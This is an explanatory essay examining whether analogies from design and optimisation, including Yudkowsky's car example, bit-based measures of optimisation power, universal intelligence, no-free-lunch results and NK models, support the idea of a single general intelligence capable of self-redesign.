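# Do analogies with design and optimisation support general claims about intelligence?

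## The argument from designed things to general intelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence often describe a mind as an optimiser, a system that searches an enormous number of possibilities and finds one of the few that work. Some conclude that intelligence is one general power, so a system that designs one kind of thing well will soon design most things well, including itself. Critics answer that cars, economies, programs and brains are collections of specialised parts, and that nobody can identify a single quantity inside them that could increase. The disagreement goes back at least to the 1950s, and well-known researchers were still debating it publicly in December 2025.

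The most compact version of the optimiser picture is a car example from a 2008 blog essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay later became a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. If the parts or atoms of a traveller's car were rearranged at random, the result would almost never be something that travels, even a cart, let alone something the traveller would like as much as the car. So whatever made the car must have been able to find one of the tiny fraction of possible arrangements that would suit the traveller so well.

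An artefact is a thing that someone made to serve a purpose, such as a car, a circuit or a program. An optimisation process is any process that reliably finds rare, highly ranked outcomes in a large space of possibilities, and its optimisation power is how small a target it hits, usually measured in bits. A car is improbable only compared with a random draw from all the ways of arranging its materials, since cars are common once car factories exist. Yudkowsky described both natural selection and human engineering as optimisation processes, though he admitted that this description is approximate because neither evolution nor people have consistent preferences.

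The argument moves from cars to intelligence by first considering animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. Evolution produced both of them and all other life, so for most of Earth's history it produced a far wider range of designs than any brain did. Humans also design many kinds of things, and they do it much faster. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can put together a machine with a hundred interdependent elements in an afternoon. But humans have not redesigned the brain that does the designing. A machine that could rewrite its own design would escape that limit, an idea the statistician I. J. Good had already published in 1965.

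Yudkowsky did not set this out as a list, and he warned that it was analogical reasoning, good at best for qualitative predictions and resting on other beliefs that he had yet to explain. Written out, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Good designs are rare among the possible ones.
2. Producing them takes optimisation.
3. Optimisation is one kind of power, which varies in amount.
4. A process that is strong in one domain has that power in other domains, or can soon get it.
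5. A system that designs well can therefore redesign itself.

Premises 1 and 2 are widely accepted. The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby argued for them in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), using the trigonometric identity cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2^73 possible strings of that length. Ashby estimated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce the right string over a hundred thousand times a second. They produce the wrong strings just as readily, so the difficulty lies in selecting among candidates, not generating them. Hanson also accepted this part of the argument. When Yudkowsky described the origin of life as the beginning of search, Hanson replied that he could not imagine Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about anything important in that account.

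The dispute begins at premise 3, that optimisation is one kind of power, and intensifies at premise 4, that strength in one domain carries over to others. General intelligence here means competence, or the ability to acquire it, over a wide range of different tasks. Narrow success means performance at or above expert level on one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, a chess computer that outplays humans but, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out, cannot apply that ability to any unrelated problem. Some researchers doubt that even people have general intelligence. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had told a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that human intelligence only looks general. Demis Hassabis, who runs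 Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

Premise 3 may owe part of its appeal to an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". In *When Machines Improve Machines* (2016/2024) and related essays, Magnus Vinding complains that people switch between two meanings of the word: cognitive ability, the sort of thing an IQ test samples, and the ability to achieve goals in general. He notes that if everyone had an IQ of 200 tomorrow, our cars would drive no faster and our power plants would be no more efficient. Even if someone defines intelligence as success at everything, showing that a machine has more cognitive ability does not show that it will succeed at everything.

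All the doubts about premise 4 also apply to premise 5, self-redesign. Premise 5 raises a further doubt, because a superb designer of cars might be hopeless at designing minds.

An older objection, which would refute premise 5 if it held, is that a machine can do only what its designer made it do, so it can never out-design its designer. Ashby discussed this in a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay the person who built it, and again in his 1956 article. He answered that selection can happen in two stages. A man shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running without violating conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Similarly, someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a small selection, and a secretary with a directory then picks that plumber's number out of 50,000. A designer needs only enough selectivity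 to set up whatever does most of the selecting.

For games at least, Ashby was right that a machine can outplay its designer. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play far better than Samuel did. Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, had four needles and about 300,000 random settings of its components, and it ran through settings until all four needles were stable at the centre. Ashby had not foreseen which settings would work, but he had fixed what counted as working, and the machine only searched for settings that met that criterion. A machine can therefore outperform its designer without having any breadth, so a yes to Ashby's question removes an obstacle to premise 5 but does not support premise 4.

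### The rival picture

Critics can grant that the car is highly improbable and still deny that any single strong designer produced it. Thousands of specialists made it from thousands of parts, many of which had been improved separately over a long time. Perhaps none of these people could have made a car from scratch. On this view, enough small, local improvements can add up to an improbable whole without any great general power at any stage.

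The idea goes back at least to Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), in which the sceptic Philo attacks the argument that the order in nature proves a divine designer. Philo says that a fine ship gives us a high opinion of its carpenter, but we then find "a stupid mechanic" who copied others, in an art that had improved slowly over ages of trials and mistakes. He also gives the example of a scale. If one pan rises, we know there is a weight in the other, but not whether it is one solid mass or a heap of smaller ones. If the weight needed is far greater than that of any single body we have seen, a heap becomes the better guess.

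Ashby's arithmetic supports the critics here, whether or not he intended it to. Suppose a design has a thousand components with a hundred options each. Trying every combination, at one a second, would take a number of years almost two thousand digits long. If each component can be chosen independently, trying all 100,000 options takes a little over a day. A design that is one of an astronomical number of possibilities may therefore have come from many small searches, provided its parts are independent enough. Real parts are never quite independent, so this example is the most favourable case.

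Modern versions of the picture attribute design to whole societies. Hanson claimed in the debate that most tools need thousands of small insights in addition to the few key ideas that make an inventor famous, and that these small insights usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, where large teams of people and computers design the next chips, and the faster chips then improve the software that helps design the ones after that. Intel is in that sense a superhuman designer that improves itself, and by Naam's account its percentage growth has slowed as it has grown larger.

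Perhaps the mind was built in the same way. On this view, a brain is a set of modules, each specialised for a subtask and more strongly connected internally than to other parts, and "intelligence" is a loose name for what the modules achieve together.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that people forget the brain because it is always there. For example, they credit the scientific method with the achievements of science, but he suggested that chimpanzees told to test their ideas by experiment would not get far. The same goes for the specialists who made the car. Those who worked on the engine and those who worked on the tyres know different things, but they learned them with the same kind of brain, and no number of beavers could replace them. This is a fair point, and a defender of the rival view has to account for it. But it does not show that the human brain works by one general power, since a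 shared set of modules might serve equally well.

### Three questions that get mixed up

The producer is the system that does the designing, and the product is the thing it designs. We can ask three questions about them. The first is whether the product has parts, as a car does, since a mechanic can change the brakes without touching the engine. The second is whether the producer has parts, as a car company does if one team designs the engines and another the seats. The third is how far the producer's ability reaches, which for a beaver is as far as dams.

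People on both sides infer one of three things from another: how many specialised parts a product has, how many its producer has, and how wide a range of things the producer can make. None of these inferences is safe. Natural selection is a very simple producer that works by mutation, recombination and reproduction, yet it made cats, which are far more complicated and full of specialised organs. The parts in a product are therefore weak evidence about the parts in its producer. Natural selection also made dinosaurs and butterflies, so a producer with hardly any internal structure can have a very wide range. A modern economy has a wide range too, but it consists of millions of specialised people and firms. A beaver's brain has many parts, but beavers can make very few kinds of things.

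"A car is just a collection of parts" is therefore a poor objection to general intelligence, because it describes the product rather than whatever designed it. Proof that the brain consists of modules would not be enough to refute general intelligence either, since the modules together might handle a wide range of problems. Yudkowsky's example is also limited by its focus on the product. The car's improbability measures how much selection went into it, but doesn't show whether one producer or ten thousand did the selecting, or whether any of them could have designed a different kind of product.

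### When an analogy counts as evidence

These arguments all rely on comparisons: minds with evolution, AI projects with companies, and brains with cars. Hume held that the less alike two cases are, the weaker the evidence such a comparison gives. Because we have seen blood circulate in some people, we are sure that it circulates in others. If we had seen it only in frogs, we could only presume that it circulates in people. Hume's character Philo reports that those who inferred from the circulation of blood in animals that sap circulates in plants turned out to be wrong.

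The rule also needs a way to pick out which similarities matter, because any two things are alike in countless ways. According to the psychologists Gentner and Smith (2013), an analogy supports an inference when the same structure of relations holds in both cases, whatever the things themselves look like. Yudkowsky's *Failure by Analogy* (2008) describes inventors who lacked such a basis. They built machines with flapping wings because birds flap and birds fly, and the machines did not fly. The Wright brothers also looked at birds, but they could explain how their aircraft flew without mentioning them, because the wings push air downward and this holds the plane up. Hanson commented that Yudkowsky seemed only to be telling people to prefer better analogies.

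Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in November 2008. Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) rejects the contrast between surface and deep likeness. He argued that we use abstractions, which drop some details and keep others, and that the right one depends on the purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To judge it as wall decoration, you need its texture and colour, and for that purpose a hammer may really be similar to a mask. For the arrival of machine minds, Hanson proposed abstractions from the study of innovation and economic growth, which treat the arrival of humans, farming and industry as relevantly similar earlier cases. Yudkowsky preferred abstractions about optimisation, and the two disagreed about which set suited the question.

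In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied by demanding to know where an abstraction comes from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because one knows his biochemistry and how the poison acts, even without having seen such a death. Both predictions put Socrates in a class, but only the biochemical one gives a reason for drawing the class there. Yudkowsky thought that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion. Hanson answered that he had a reason for the grouping, since Yudkowsky's own scenario involved sudden growth in the overall capability of a system that runs mainly on knowledge, and thousands of economists had spent decades testing ideas about such systems.

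Yudkowsky's standard is the harder one to meet. His dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) cites the engineers of the first Moon landing, who had to pick in advance, from many designs, one with the very rare property of landing on the Moon. They could do it because they knew how each screw behaved. Nobody in 2008 knew the parts of a machine mind in that way, and one reader of the exchange asked how much either man thought he knew about the underlying mechanics. Yudkowsky's own record shows the risk of reasoning without that knowledge. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) he mocked the hope that a neural network would think because it resembled a brain, calling it science by voodoo doll, and a later reader remarked that the passage "has aged poorly". He was right that a loose resemblance was weak evidence that the network would think, but the weakness of that argument was not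 evidence that it wouldn't.

Another reader in 2008 pointed out that if Hanson's idea of a singularity was very broad, so was Yudkowsky's idea of an optimisation process. That objection is relevant to the car example. The makers of cars, cats and dams all reliably find rare arrangements that serve some end, and this similarity is enough to extend premises 1 and 2 from cars to minds, but not premise 4. Natural selection, beavers and human engineers are all optimisation processes, yet they differ greatly in what they can achieve, so knowing only that something is an optimisation process does not tell you how far its ability will extend.

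## Measuring a mind by the designs it produces

Premise 3, that optimisation is one kind of power which varies in amount, would be easier to defend if someone could measure the amount. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do it in two blog essays of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. You need a space of possible outcomes, a measure of its size (for a finite list, you just count) and a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worse to better. You then count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes:

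optimisation power in bits = −log2 (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A result that half of all random picks would match scores 1 bit, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20. Good designs are usually far rarer than one in a million, so the logarithm keeps the figures manageable. Yudkowsky remarked that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

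Suppose a product has ten independent components, and each comes in 1,000 versions, of which one works. Picking the working version of one component scores log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Only one of the 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible products works. Multiplying the ten fractions of 1/1,000 adds their bits, so building that product scores about 100 bits.

Ten specialists who each understand only one component can build this product together, for a joint score of 100 bits. A single engineer who understands all ten components gets the same score, because the calculation includes nothing about the producer, such as how it is built or how broad its abilities are.

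Premise 3 is true in the weak sense that we can put a beaver, a chess computer and a car company on one scale of bits. But that doesn't show that they share a single ability, just as pricing a haircut and a submarine in dollars doesn't show that a single skill produces both.

### What goes into the number

Even as a common scale, the measure in bits is less reliable than it seems, because it depends on which alternatives are counted. Suppose the manufacturer adds 999,000 useless versions of each component to the catalogue. The same product now scores about 200 bits, although people who already know which versions work have no more to do than before. The problem is severe for a car, whose score depends on whether you compare it with other arrangements of its atoms, other arrangements of its parts, or only other vehicles that run.

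When the possibilities form a continuum, you can't count them, so you have to decide how much weight to give each region. Suppose a nozzle's hole can be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 micrometres wide, and the nozzle works if the hole is between 1 and 2. If you spread the possibilities evenly over widths, the working range is 1/999 of the space, and hitting it counts as about 10 bits. If you spread them evenly over the logarithm of the width, which is just as reasonable for sizes, it counts as only 3.3 bits. A later review of such proposals, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), starts from a default distribution, which describes what you'd expect to happen if you did nothing or took some default action. This helps when there is an obvious default, but there isn't one for designing a car, since the alternative to designing it isn't arranging its atoms at random.

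The preference ordering matters just as much. Suppose one of the ten specialists works alone, gets her own component right, and fits the other nine at random, and all nine fail. A buyer who cares only about her component will credit her with 10 bits. A buyer who ranks products by how many components work will credit her with about 6.6, because roughly one random product in a hundred has at least one working component. A buyer who cares only whether the whole product works will credit her with zero, because no product ranks lower than hers.

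The measure also requires some way to tell what a process prefers. Any sequence of 30 coin flips would score 30 bits if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should credit a system with preferences only if doing so shortens our overall description of what it does. With Deep Blue it does, because we can predict that it will win much more easily than we can predict its moves. With a coin that always lands heads it doesn't, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads". Hanson commented under *Optimization* that without a narrow enough prior on preferences we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something, but added that in practice this didn't seem to be much of a problem. He was probably right about chess computers and car makers, whose aims hardly change from one occasion to the next. There is no similar rule for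 choosing which space to use.

Yudkowsky also treated a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser was at work, since the score measures how surprising the result would be without one. But a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if you know any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimiser was involved, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

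### Tiny targets that are easy to hit

The most damaging criticism came from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who was working on formal definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind. He pointed out that even a tiny target in an enormous space is easy to hit if the space has a simple structure. On a smooth hill, for example, you can find the top by walking upwards. But a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there's no slope, or if the slopes lead the wrong way.

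A commenter named Toby gave an example under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky's follow-up essay. One task is to output 10 million identical bits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Another task is to output 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits of optimisation. Yet producing the song is much harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code.

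Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because a person sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. Producing the identical bits would indeed be harder for someone who could only submit random guesses and be told "right" or "wrong". Another commenter answered that it would become the easy task again if the tester gave graded scores, because a guesser could then improve step by step. The difficulty depends on what the searcher can find out along the way, which the measure in bits leaves out. For the ten-component product, someone earns 100 bits whether they can test components separately, which takes at most 10,000 tests, or can test only finished products, which may take 10^30.

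Yudkowsky distinguished between how hard a problem feels, how much optimisation goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. Deep Blue's programmers made one large effort, and after that they could win any number of chess games by pressing a button, while Deep Blue still had to search for good moves in every game. He thought it fairer to compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers with something like natural selection, which also builds players. The distinction is sensible, but Legg didn't think it justified using the bits "to quantify the power of a mind", as Yudkowsky had proposed. Legg replied that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

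By the end of October Yudkowsky accepted that some spaces are easier to search than others. He suggested asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. That would distinguish the identical bits from the song. But answering that question would require a space of algorithms and a measure on it, so the choices described above would all recur for algorithms.

### Adding efficiency and breadth

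Natural selection shows why the bits alone can't measure intelligence. It has hit extremely small targets, such as cats and eagles, without understanding anything. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky calls it an accidental process that "basically just started happening one day". He guesses that human engineers would far outdo biology if they had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments.

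He therefore defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many different domains while using few resources, and never equated it with raw optimisation power. He included efficiency to rank engineers above evolution, and breadth to rank people above bees and Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used, but he admitted that this was "very naive". His example compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but an 80-bit target is a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one. A blind guesser needs about a trillion tries to hit a 40-bit target, and with twice as many it can expect to hit only a 41-bit target. The second mind is therefore almost certainly far better designed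 than the first.

One participant in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an online discussion of the same problem, argued that the original score already implicitly accounts for the use of resources such as processor cycles and memory. That is true only if the agent's preferences include saving resources, because an agent that doesn't care how much electricity it uses loses no bits for using more.

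Hanson thought the division made little sense and recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task depends on each input and each feature of the producer. You could then ask how much more a producer would achieve with a bit more memory, or time, or whatever feature you decide to call intelligence. Hanson warned that even this would be hard, because someone has to group different tasks together and decide which features count. Yudkowsky worried mainly about how to value resources. Economists can compare steel with labour because both have market prices, but those prices depend on how clever the people in the market are, and a smarter system might value steel quite differently. Ideas are also hard to count as resources. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and it's unclear how many units of memory someone has used by drawing on a thousand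 memories to write an essay.

He ended up saying that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which only some pairs have a definite winner. If one mind designs better bridges than another with the same time and memory, it ranks higher for bridges. But if one needs less memory and more time than the other, there may be no answer as to which is more efficient.

This is a larger concession for premise 3 than it sounds. If a quantity varies in amount, as mass does, any two things that have it can be compared, and either one has more or they are equal. A partial ordering still lets Yudkowsky say that people outrank mice, and it would let him rank a machine above people if the machine did everything better with the same resources. It gives him no general way to combine a machine's strengths and weaknesses into a single measure of its intelligence.

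Breadth is even harder to quantify. Yudkowsky valued it because a broad mind can leave the domain in which its opponent is strong. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue at chess, but if the rules had let him do anything, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That takes very few bits compared with examining hundreds of millions of positions a second, and Deep Blue could not have stopped him. An agent can therefore win with a little optimisation in the right place, which is one more reason not to treat breadth as just more bits. Anyone measuring breadth would also have to decide which domains to include and how much weight to give their range. Toby asked for a worked example that gave a figure for intelligence and not only for optimisation power. Yudkowsky had already conceded that nobody can calculate even optimisation power exactly for real-world problems, and he compared it to ideal probability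 theory, a standard that practical methods can only approximate.

### Who gets the credit for a car

All of this assumes that we know which process did the optimising. A reader named Will pointed out that a person with the same genes could build much better machines today than in the early 1900s because of the discoveries made since. He wrote that he might manage a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter, or at best a wooden bicycle, on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science" as well as a crew of engineers. This was one of his reasons for speaking of optimisation processes instead of optimisers.

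Credit is hard to divide when contributors depend on each other. Suppose an engineer builds the ten-component product with a handbook, and neither would be any use without the other. Removing either one reduces the score from 100 bits to zero. If each gets credit for what would be lost without it, the credit adds up to 200 bits for a product that scores 100.

Money and luck raise a similar problem. Hanson said early on that it was unclear how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world far better than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

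At the end of October 2008, Yudkowsky took Hanson to be asking what use a general concept of intelligence would be in economics. He responded by asking where the design of a car comes from. He granted that car designers and hedge-fund managers have different skills because they went to different schools, which different academic traditions built up over generations. But he again argued that all these traditions depend on the brain that people share, and that without it there would be no cars.

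That shows that the brain is necessary, which few people would deny, but not how much of the credit it deserves. Yudkowsky traced the causes one step further back, to the natural selection that produced the brain, and natural selection is just as necessary to every car. One commenter compared our shared brain design to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and loads its real software, and said that what such a system can do depends on what it loads. Another asked how accepting the argument should change what an economist expects to see.

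Whether a car is mainly a product of its designer's brain or of her culture depends on whom you compare her with. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without building a car, so nearly all the difference between them and a modern engineer is culture. Most of the difference between the engineer and a chimpanzee raised in the same culture is the brain. Yudkowsky had the chimpanzee in mind and Hanson had the history of the economy in mind, and a car is good evidence for both of their views.

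### Scoring an agent in every possible environment

Legg had a more ambitious measure of his own. With the theorist Marcus Hutter he had surveyed dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula, which builds in the breadth that the bits leave out:

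Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent. An environment μ is anything computable that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game against a fixed opponent. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen reference machine. This machine must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it to 1/1,024.

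An agent that is good only at chess scores badly on this measure, because chess is one environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter decide in advance how much each environment counts, so their formula gives each agent a single number and any two agents can be compared. A single number needn't reflect a single ability. A decathlon total combines ten events, but being good at the javelin doesn't make anyone faster over 1,500 metres. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent works or how much computing it uses. A gigantic table that listed the right action for every situation would score exactly as well as a compact program that acted the same way, and so would a large enough bundle of specialists.

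The weights depend on the reference machine, so one can choose a machine that favours a particular environment. Take any universal machine and alter it so that the one-bit program "1" starts a game of Go against a fixed opponent, while any program that starts with 0 runs as it would have on the original machine without that 0. The altered machine is still universal, but Go now has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2. An agent that gets full reward at Go and nothing elsewhere now scores 1/2, and an agent that gets nothing at Go can't score higher, however well it does elsewhere.

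Nobody would choose this machine in good faith, but requiring a simple machine doesn't settle the choice, because simplicity again depends on the language used to describe the machine. Hibbard (2008) showed that Legg and Hutter's measure can be unbiased only if the universal Turing machine is constrained in some way. Another, practical problem is that no program can compute K for every environment. The formula is valuable as a precise account of what breadth could mean, but people have to supply their own judgement about which environments matter.

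### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Counting all environments equally would avoid that judgement and might seem fairer. Hibbard adapted the measure to finite machines and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version, related to a theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready (1997).

Their theorem concerns search. There is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and an objective function f assigns a score to each candidate. A search algorithm tests one candidate after another and never tests the same one twice. It may use everything it has seen so far to choose the next. Let d be any particular sequence of scores from the first m tests. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

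Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible functions f

If every possible function is equally likely, all algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. So they have the same average performance, however you judge those scores. An algorithm that always moves towards better candidates does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

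A small case makes it plausible. If each of three candidates either works or fails, there are eight possible functions. Whatever order you test the candidates in, you find a working one on the first test for four of the functions, on the second for two, and on the third for one. For the remaining function, no candidate works. Choosing the order cleverly doesn't help, because the results so far carry no information about the untested candidates. After a failure on the first test, for example, four functions remain, and each untested candidate works in exactly half of them.

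The theorem proves that nothing can beat blind search on average over all possible problems, but this doesn't make general intelligence impossible, because almost all of those problems have almost no pattern to exploit. Among problems with a million candidate solutions that each work or fail, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the complete list of results. Real problems are more regular. A slightly thicker beam usually holds slightly more weight, and brakes that worked this morning usually work this afternoon. Yudkowsky replied to the theorem that the human domain is something like fairly simple processes in an orderly universe. That domain is a tiny part of what is mathematically possible, but it still includes bridges, bacteria and tax law.

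Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) later showed that algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among its candidates always gives a function in the set. The set of smooth functions fails this condition, because shuffling the heights on a smooth hill can make it jagged. So some algorithms can be better than others across all smooth problems, and one mind could be better than another across the much messier set of problems in the world.

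The theorem does establish that a searcher beats blind guessing only if its assumptions fit the problem, and where they don't fit, it can do worse than guessing. Natural selection relies on the fact that small changes to a working organism often leave it working. The engineer who needs only 10,000 tests for the ten-component product relies on being able to judge each component separately. If the components interacted in an arbitrary way, her method wouldn't work, and she would have to search 10^30 products. A machine that designs excellent cars must therefore have some good assumptions about cars, whether its builders put them in or it learned them. Some of these, such as the assumption that similar designs behave alike, may work just as well for aircraft or drugs, and others may hold only for cars. We can't tell from the machine's score on cars what proportion of its assumptions apply more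 widely.

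## When an artefact is a collection of parts and when it is one whole

The engineer who needs only 10,000 tests for her ten-component product can judge each component on its own. Critics of general intelligence often assume that the parts of real artefacts can also be judged separately. Whether they are right depends on how strongly the parts affect one another.

The critics' best-known argument is a story about two watchmakers that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon told in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Hora and Tempus make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only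 the assembly he is working on.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

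Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The exact figure is about half that, which is still more than large enough to support his argument. If q is the chance of adding a part without an interruption, the expected number of steps needed to add n parts in a row is (q^−n − 1)/(1 − q). For 1,000 parts this is about 2.3 million. For ten parts it is about 10.6, so Hora needs about 1,170 steps per watch, and Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon's figure is too high because he counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's assemblies, which is the average loss in an interruption, although a finished assembly takes ten.

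Hora planned his subassemblies, but Simon thought the same advantage would exist without a planner. Combinations of parts that happen to be stable last long enough to become parts of bigger combinations. He concluded that most complex things in nature consist of parts within parts because, among the possible complex forms, those are the ones that had time to evolve. He also warned against taking the numbers seriously for biology. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a later simulation with a similar result. Arthur and Polak evolved logic circuits and found that complex designs emerged only if designs of intermediate complexity came first.

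Simon's argument is about which designs are likely to get made, not which are best. Tempus's watches were as good as Hora's. Some excellent designs might hardly ever appear because they have no stable subassemblies, so nobody can build them in stages.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems interact only weakly compared with the parts inside each one. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building has one temperature. So for the first few hours you can predict the temperatures in one room while ignoring the other rooms, and after that one temperature is enough to describe each room.

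Many artefacts are nearly decomposable. A tyre designer needs to know how heavy the car is and how fast it goes, but not how the valves in its engine open. Simon thought economies were nearly decomposable too, since the price of a commodity depends mostly on a few other commodities and on overall quantities such as the average price level. But he made an exception for consumers, whose spending has strong links to most industries. Since some parts of a system can be strongly linked to the rest, it helps to know what happens as the links get stronger.

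### How links block piecemeal improvement

In the late 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised the NK model to study this, with genes as the components. N is the number of components, and K is the number of other components that affect each one's contribution to the whole. In the simplest version each component comes in two variants, so there are 2^N possible designs. Each component's contribution is a random number, drawn separately for every combination of its own variant and those of the K others. The value of a design is the average of the N contributions.

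A tinkerer might change one component at a time and keep each change that raises the value. She has to stop when she reaches a local peak, a design that no single change can improve. Much better designs may exist, but she would have to change two or more components together to reach them.

If K is 0, there is only one peak. The better variant of each component is the same whatever the others are, so with ten components she needs at most ten changes to reach the best design. *Models of Extinction*, a review of evolutionary models, notes that such landscapes are named after Mount Fuji because they slope smoothly up to a single summit.

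If K is N − 1, every component affects every other, and changing one replaces all the contributions with new random numbers. A design's value is then unrelated to the values of its neighbours. With ten components, each design has ten neighbours that differ from it by one change. Any of these eleven designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that a given design is a peak is 1/11. There are 1,024 designs, so on average about 93 are peaks. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) gives the general formula, 2^N/(N + 1), which comes to nearly 50,000 for 20 components. The tinkerer will almost certainly stop at one of the worse peaks, and the typical peak also gets lower as N grows.

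Most artefacts lie somewhere between these extremes, where which components interact matters as well as how many. Suppose the ten components form two groups of five, and each component affects all the others in its group but none outside it. K is 4, and there are on average about 28 peaks, so a tinkerer who changes one component at a time will probably still get stuck. But an engineer who knows about the groups can find the best of the 1,024 designs in 64 tests, by trying all 32 versions of one group and then all 32 versions of the other. This case favours the critics most, because two specialists could each work on one group without ever talking to each other.

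The problem persists in large systems even when the links are weak. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), mathematicians have proved for some special cases, including one in which K is only 1, that the number of local peaks grows exponentially with N. But the contributions in the model are random, unlike those in a car. An engineer who understands why a bigger engine needs a different gearbox can change both at once and avoid the dip in performance that would have stopped the tinkerer.

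The same idea has a counterpart for costs. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a component at random and changes it, which also gives new random costs to every component that depends on it. She keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls. If every change affects the same number of components, the cost of the whole technology is approximately

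c(t) = c(0) × (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd))

Here c(t) is the cost after t attempts, c(0) is the starting cost, and t₀ is a constant that determines how long it takes for the cost to start falling steadily. Each change affects d components, including the one the inventor picked, and γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. If γ is 1, a random new version is equally likely to have any cost between zero and the maximum. If γ is 2, very cheap versions are rarer, and the chance of finding one below a given low cost is proportional to the square of that cost.

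The exponent comes from how quickly improvements become rare as the cost falls. When γ = 1 and a change affects only one component, halving that component's cost also halves the chance that the next random version will be cheaper still. If the change affects three components instead, their new costs together must be below the old total, and halving that total cuts the chance to an eighth. In general, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). Each success removes, on average, about the same fraction of the cost, so the cost falls at a rate proportional to c^(γd+1), and solving that equation gives the formula.

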